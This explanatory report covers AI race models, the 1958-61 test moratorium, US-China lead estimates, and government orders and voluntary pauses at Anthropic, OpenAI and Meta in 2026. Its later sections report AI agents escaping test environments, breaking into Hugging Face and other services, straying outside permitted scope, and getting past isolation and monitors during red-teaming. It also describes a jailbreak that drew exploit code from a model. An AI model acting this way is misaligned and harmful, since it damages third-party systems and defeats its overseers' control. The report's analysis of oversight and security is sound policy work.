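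The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More information also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it must cut more corners the closer its rival is.

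The results on teams and information have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. When both enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, so no team can wait, watch the others or retaliate. The model therefore can't show whether an agreement would last. It is also crude to treat skill as a random draw and enmity as the same between every pair of teams.

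Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is compatible with the earlier model, in which faster detection helps, because the two concern different information. The warning is about knowing how capable rivals are, while the repeated game requires knowing whether they are keeping a promise. Inspectors would ideally report whether rivals are keeping the promise without revealing their capabilities. That may be difficult, because training a stronger model both breaks the promise and creates the new capability.

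### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, which put pressure on the United States to respond. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, President Eisenhower had already told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot".

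Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. Soviet scientists tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped. Meanwhile the American, Soviet and British governments were negotiating over a permanent ban in Geneva.

The American military disliked the halt to nuclear testing from the start. Near the end of the planned year, Eisenhower extended it by two months despite objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to develop compact weapons with less fallout, Time reported. At the end of 1959 he declared the country free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the United States did not resume. After John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium was delaying weapons development and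 endangering national security, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The Geneva talks stalled largely over verification. In March 1961 the United States and Britain offered to reduce the number of on-site inspections from 20 to as few as 12, and the number of monitoring posts on Soviet territory from 21 to 19, as the Australian prime minister recounted (Menzies, *Statement by the Prime Minister*). The Soviet government still thought this would bring too many foreigners into the country.

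On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. One of its complaints was that France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had been testing since 1960. American intelligence learned of the announcement in advance, but so late that officials were still drafting a reply that evening, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

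The three governments had kept the moratorium for almost three years, even though it was an unverified promise between enemies. They did so partly because scientists could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, so a secret test of that kind would soon have been discovered. Small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes.

Detecting the first explosion quickly was not enough, though. The Soviet Union must have spent months preparing its tests, and the United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The k in the simple model should therefore include the time to respond as well as the time to notice. An AI developer could similarly obey a pause on training while preparing data and computers for its end, then start well ahead of a rival that had reassigned its engineers.

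That October Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed returning to a moratorium without controls. In 1963 the three governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they had failed to agree on inspections.

### The argument from China

Opponents of an American slowdown most often argue that the United States leads China in AI by only months, that Chinese developers will not stop just because American ones do, and that the country with the best AI will gain great military and economic power. They conclude that a slowdown longer than the lead would give that power to an authoritarian government.

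In September 2026, when Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and asked the government to keep advanced chips away from China to give them more room to slow down.

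Beijing reacted angrily to that second request. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, dismissed the company heads' appeals in the paper's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

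In the reported remarks, Guo did not say whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. The remarks are weak evidence that China would refuse a reciprocal offer, because Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, including chip restrictions. An offer of mutual restraint has to leave both sides better off than a race would, and Beijing could reasonably doubt that this one did. But chip restrictions also reduce the risk to the United States if China does not reciprocate, so dropping them would have made it harder to win support for the proposal in Washington.

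### How much China gains by following closely

The argument from China assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes this. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another and would have to work harder with no one in front.

The best-known form of drafting is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk also counts as drafting the use of published research, stolen secrets, and training data bought more cheaply months after American companies paid a premium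 for it.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting behind American developers. The second figure rests largely on work by IFP, a Washington think tank. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap.

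ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the United States limits the computing power that its developers use or their use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would then shorten today's lead by about three months, leaving roughly half of it. Cutting computing power by three quarters would eliminate the lead, if drafting stayed as valuable as it is now.

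In the second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before release. Chinese developers would wait longer for models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk acknowledges that longer testing would not slow the growth of capabilities.

Several parts of the analysis are shaky:

- The observed gap is uncertain. Hindustan Times put it at three to six months in October, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that it might grow to nine. ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the usual estimate, because American companies often keep their best models unreleased for longer.
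- The value of drafting is even less certain. Nobody has observed Chinese AI without it, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind IFP's estimate scarce. A smaller advantage from computing power combined with less drafting would fit the observed gap equally well.
- American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its early measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways round. If such measures last, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would hold China back less.
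- An average hides differences between skills. ChinaTalk itself says that China has drafted most, and come closest, in autonomous coding, which may be the most dangerous skill because it helps with both hacking and building better AI.

Chinese developers might also start doing more of their own research. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying could close the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). An American slowdown would give others the same reason to change. They would still be short of chips, so this would probably take longer than a pause of a few months.

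ChinaTalk's argument is therefore strongest for a modest slowdown. It weakens the claim that China gains a month for every month the United States delays, but it gives little reason to think the United States could stop for a year or two and still be ahead.

Gan (2026) makes a similar point with equations in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The model doesn't independently confirm ChinaTalk's view, since Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of copying to match them.

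The model's more original result is that a pause both countries agree to becomes more expensive to monitor the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can move faster the longer it has waited. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must pay for closer monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

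In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, and Gan says some of the payoffs are not based on evidence. But the mechanism seems sound, and it means an agreement can become unstable even if both sides have kept it.

Better estimates of the US lead over China may not settle the argument in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian reports asking people there how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to believe China is catching up, such as its plentiful electricity, even though electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. A government can reasonably want a safety margin when estimates of the lead range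 from three to nine months. But if officials never say how large the margin should be, they can use the need for one to oppose a slowdown at any lead.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic faced the same problem with its American competitors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

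Anthropic's old promise to pause was unconditional, so in a prisoner's dilemma it would have left Anthropic with the worst payoff whenever its rivals kept racing. It also gave rivals no reason to stop, since Anthropic would have paused whatever they did. A company under enough pressure would probably break such a promise, and Anthropic may simply be more honest about that in the new version.

Anthropic's condition for pausing makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model becomes more careful only as its lead grows. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would if the top two were level.

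Under the rule, a company that wants to be able to pause also has a reason to get further ahead first. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. Rivals can't easily tell whether a company is building a lead so that it can pause or just trying to win, and they have reason to speed up either way.

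A promise to pause if competitors also pause would avoid some of these problems. It could work between equals and would give each company a reason to hold back. But unlike pausing alone, it would require each company to know what the others were doing.

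## Government requests to AI companies and the threat behind them

If a government makes refusing a request worse for a company than complying, the company can decide to comply without knowing what its rivals are doing. OpenAI agreed to a request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when it had just seen how an order had affected its main competitor, Anthropic.

### How a threat makes a request work

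Economists have studied such requests mostly in pollution control, where regulators often ask a firm to cut its emissions while a law is still only a possibility. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that bargains with a firm in this position. In simplified form, the firm complies when

c < pK

where c is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the government will compel the firm if it refuses, and K is what compulsion would cost the firm. K is usually higher than c, because an order may demand more and leaves the firm less choice about how to meet it.

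Suppose a company would lose 10 by complying and 40 if compelled. A 25% chance of compulsion is enough to make complying worthwhile, since 0.25 × 40 = 10. The threat can therefore work even if the company thinks the government probably won't carry it out.

The same calculation limits what a government can get by asking. If the chance of compulsion falls to 10%, this company will agree only to requests that cost it 4 or less. Segerson and Wu (2006) point out that the original model is about how much pollution control the two sides agree on, and that a weaker threat should lead them to agree on less.

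The company must also believe that complying will protect it. If the government might still compel it after it complies, with probability q, then complying costs c + qK, and the condition becomes c < (p − q)K. With q at 10%, the chance of compulsion after a refusal must reach 35% before the illustrative company complies. A government that punishes companies unpredictably may therefore get less cooperation, even if it frightens them more.

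Free riding returns if the threat applies to a whole industry, because each firm can hope that the others will do enough to avert it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that when firms face an emissions tax unless the industry meets a joint target, a sub-group of them still has reason to take part. Suppose five companies face an order unless at least three of them hold back. If exactly three do, the other two pay nothing, but each of the three keeps holding back because dropping out would trigger the order and raise its own cost from 10 to 40.

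The probability of compulsion also depends on politics. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models it as the result of a lobbying contest, so companies can spend money on making compulsion less likely instead of on complying.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had planned a 21 May signing ceremony for its order on reviewing AI models. It postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

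The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a covered frontier model, let the government test it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The 30-day review comes before the release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than that.

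The disclaimer of any licensing requirement applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal authority. A developer could decline the review without breaking the order, but the government could still act under an older statute. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order voluntary "in form" but pointed to the institutions it created.

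### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

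David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling a "cyber weapon" and the order as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares this account with Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic did not mention an earlier request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June.

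The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if officials applied that standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

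Outside experts also doubted the government's case. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Some suspected a motive other than security, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. But officials may still have had a real security concern, since Amazon's researchers reported the problem even though Amazon had an investment in Anthropic to protect.

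On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after an absence of about 19 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used the time to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests.

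### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable. According to The Straits Times, US officials wanted early access to frontier models to identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before wide release. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the officials approved OpenAI's early users customer by customer.

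OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In its tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its highest level of cyber risk. But it acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases.

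Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Quartz (2026) judged that the restrictions had gone beyond the voluntary review in the June order. That is partly a matter of interpretation, because the order does provide for trusted partners, but it describes developers and officials choosing them together. The scheme didn't exist yet, so OpenAI had no written terms to rely on.

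### How far OpenAI's agreement was voluntary

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, so its restraint was voluntary in the sense used here. But it may have agreed mainly because it feared a government order, and a rough calculation shows how likely an order would have had to seem for that fear to explain its decision.

Suppose OpenAI expected the preview to delay its full launch by two weeks and, for simplicity, that a day of delay would harm it as much as a day of a ban. Fable 5's ban lasted 19 days. Fear of a ban that long would by itself justify complying only if the chance of an order was above 14/19, or about 74%. But on 26 June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return, and if OpenAI feared a 60-day ban, a chance above about 23% would have been enough. These illustrative figures probably understate the threat, because withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive than launching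 it late. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, which made a sudden ban even less welcome.

Commerce could have issued an order quickly and easily. Its order to Anthropic had required only a letter, which Lutnick signed. Altman spoke to Lutnick about GPT-5.6 two days before the preview began. If Sacks's account is correct, OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic refuse a request and then receive an order.

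According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models. Officials also had a reason not to repeat the ban, since a long ban on a leading American model could shake confidence in the whole industry. OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models, and it later held back models without a government request. It also wanted a say in the review scheme that agencies were still designing.

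OpenAI would probably have accepted government testing and some kind of staged launch without the order against Anthropic. It would have been less likely to let officials approve its customers one by one, since Altman disliked that part and OpenAI's own safety case didn't depend on it. The case therefore belongs on the second rung of the ladder, a request with a threat behind it.

OpenAI agreed to a private request from officials who could ban its product, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival's public call for restraint.

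### What the two restrictions achieved

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's step | Order under export law | Request |
| Main concern | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Cyberattacks and other misuse |
| Who went without | All customers | All but about 20 approved customers |
| Length | About 19 days, with a partial return of Mythos 5 from day 14 | 13 days |
| What preceded the end | A new safeguard and four commitments | A government evaluation |

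Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Withdrawing Fable 5 probably did little for security. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker could have used one of those instead. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Stamos reached a similar one, and the government has not published evidence against it.

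The order may have mattered more for what Anthropic promised afterwards. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments were due to outlast the order, which makes them a form of persistence. However, Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years and might have promised some of this anyway.

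The GPT-5.6 preview gave CAISI and about 20 customers access to the model 13 days before everyone else. OpenAI intended to use the time to improve its safeguards, but it is unclear whether the evaluation found anything that changed the release.

Neither restriction stopped a company from training new models.

### Powers that could back a future request

A threat depends on a legal means of carrying it out. The US government has three main candidates, all better suited to limiting who can use a model than to stopping a company from training one.

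#### Export controls

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter against Anthropic. Such a letter lets the department tell a single company, in private and without public rule-making, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Because the letter names one company, that company can't leave compliance to others.

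According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its restriction to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

The main dispute is whether using a model counts as an export. American rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that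 many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply in two ways. It could argue that access makes distillation possible and so might amount to a slow release of the technology. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein does, that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled information. The second argument fits the June letter poorly, because Commerce restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers.

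A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided. Legal doubt only partly weakens the threat, because a company normally has to obey while a court considers the case. Anthropic lost its customers within hours, and a new model can be out of date before a judge rules.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. An order covering the weights would hardly affect customers, who never receive them, but it could slow development by barring foreign employees from working on the model. Those employees might include some of the researchers who would fix the flaw that worried officials.

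The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where officials can watch a physical bottleneck, and software has none. This objection is persuasive for weights that anyone can download, but less so for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as Anthropic showed by switching off both of its models in an evening.

#### Emergency economic powers

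The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury already uses it to stop American companies from selling some cloud services to Russia, so the act may cover remote access to a model more naturally than export law does.

The act also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The president would also need a suitable emergency. He could try to rely on the one declared in 2019 over foreign threats to communications technology, but that order targeted imports from adversaries, whereas a ban on using an American model abroad would restrict exports. An American company that trains a model in an American data centre may not be making any foreign transaction that the act covers.

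#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which gave lenders some antitrust protection in 1951, also lets the president make companies put defence contracts first, allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information from companies. President Biden used the act in his 2023 order on AI to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026).

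Critics of the 2023 order objected that Congress had meant the act to increase production, not to regulate software. The objection would be stronger against an order to stop production. A president might argue that the power to allocate facilities includes diverting a data centre from a training run to defence work, but that theory is apparently untested. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

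A request to delay training therefore has a weaker threat behind it than a request to delay a release. K may be just as high, but p is lower because officials have no obvious order to issue. They could increase p by persuading Congress to pass a law, or they could use other pressure, such as government contracts.

### The review scheme since August

The 60 days for designing the review scheme ran out on 1 August. A White House official said the scheme was complete by then but would not reveal what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people had expected to read the scheme because the order classifies the tests but not the scheme.

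Forlini (2026) reported that officials reviewed the draft with several large technology companies in Washington on 4 August. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller AI developers were unhappy that the government kept it private. A developer that doesn't know which models qualify can't estimate how much complying would cost or whether officials are likely to ask. The White House had still not published the scheme by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

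The administration then turned to the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised to police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from June's government scrutiny towards lighter regulation.

The pressure on companies continued. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, with a report due in 120 days. The force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies and is expected to compel testimony and documents,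 according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that receives a request from the force may therefore be dealing with an official whose agency is already investigating it.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for the controls promised in it. Those dates don't apply to the June review scheme, which apparently remains unpublished. Outsiders can't tell which models have gone through the scheme or whether any developer has refused.

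## Pauses that AI companies chose for themselves

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped some training or delayed a model, though no official had asked them to. In most cases the company was fixing its own failure, so these pauses are weaker evidence that appeals work than their timing suggests.

### GPT-2 and the letter of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a single sentence into a fairly convincing news story. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy.

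OpenAI waited nine months in 2019, longer than any pause of 2026. Waiting did it little harm because it had no commercial product then, and so no customers to lose.

The first prominent request for a pause in training came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

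No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, less than four months later. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so this hardly counts as compliance.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable for research on models' behaviour but applies less to security, since a company can protect its computers before they hold anything dangerous.

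### The employees' statement of July 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The company proposed only the option of a pause, and no development stopped as a result.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a cybersecurity test and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

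On 28 July, employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 people in the industry signed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. They wanted the US government to back a joint slowdown in frontier AI development, and did not ask any one company to stop first.

A company could therefore endorse the statement without changing anything it did. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, Fortune (2026) reported.

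The Hugging Face break-in is more likely to have prompted the statement than the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which Anthropic revealed on 30 July, two days after the statement appeared. The Straits Times article attributes the statement to break-ins by both companies' models, which is plausible only if some signatories already knew about Anthropic's.

### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

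Amodei addressed the companies directly in his essay of 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

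An outside measurement later lent some support to the first reason. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that relays these figures, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

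Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

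Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump refused outright. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman answered Trump indirectly, by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

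Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the whole plan. A company gives up nothing by agreeing in general terms that everyone should slow down, and the only specific promise in those first replies was to let evaluators in.

A few days later Altman went further, writing that OpenAI would deliberately move more slowly than it could, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. The company had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he, too, distinguished pacing from stopping.

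### What the companies stopped

The table lists the 2026 pauses that companies chose for themselves. Astra is OpenAI's flagship series, which began with GPT-6 Astra.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
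| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside cyber evaluations, riskier training environments, new product features | Other training, existing products | Several weeks | Security criteria for each reassigned team |
| Meta, disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
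| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its best models | Products on sale | 11 days | Repairs after test attacks |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its permitted scope in tests | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, no incident | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller research runs, existing products | At least six weeks | Continuing in early December |

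#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in was narrower than a pause in training. It stopped its best models from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet on its research computers. It then let jobs resume one at a time after checking them, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes.

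On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model would reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay the model's release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official who said the company had done so voluntarily.

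OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, after that training had resumed but while its largest planned run was still on hold. The Straits Times article describes this as the run that would produce Astra, but OpenAI later wrote that the runs it held back longest were for future versions. That would explain how the company could begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only six days after restarting the large run.

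OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, probably because that is the stage of training in which a model can do damage. Unlike in pretraining, the model may run programs and use tools to raise its score, and breaking out of its training environment may be one way to raise it.

#### OpenAI in September

The August repairs failed about three weeks after the large run restarted, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. Other reports give 20 September, which is more plausible because OpenAI resumed on 1 October after what it called an 11-day pause.

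During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software it used, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

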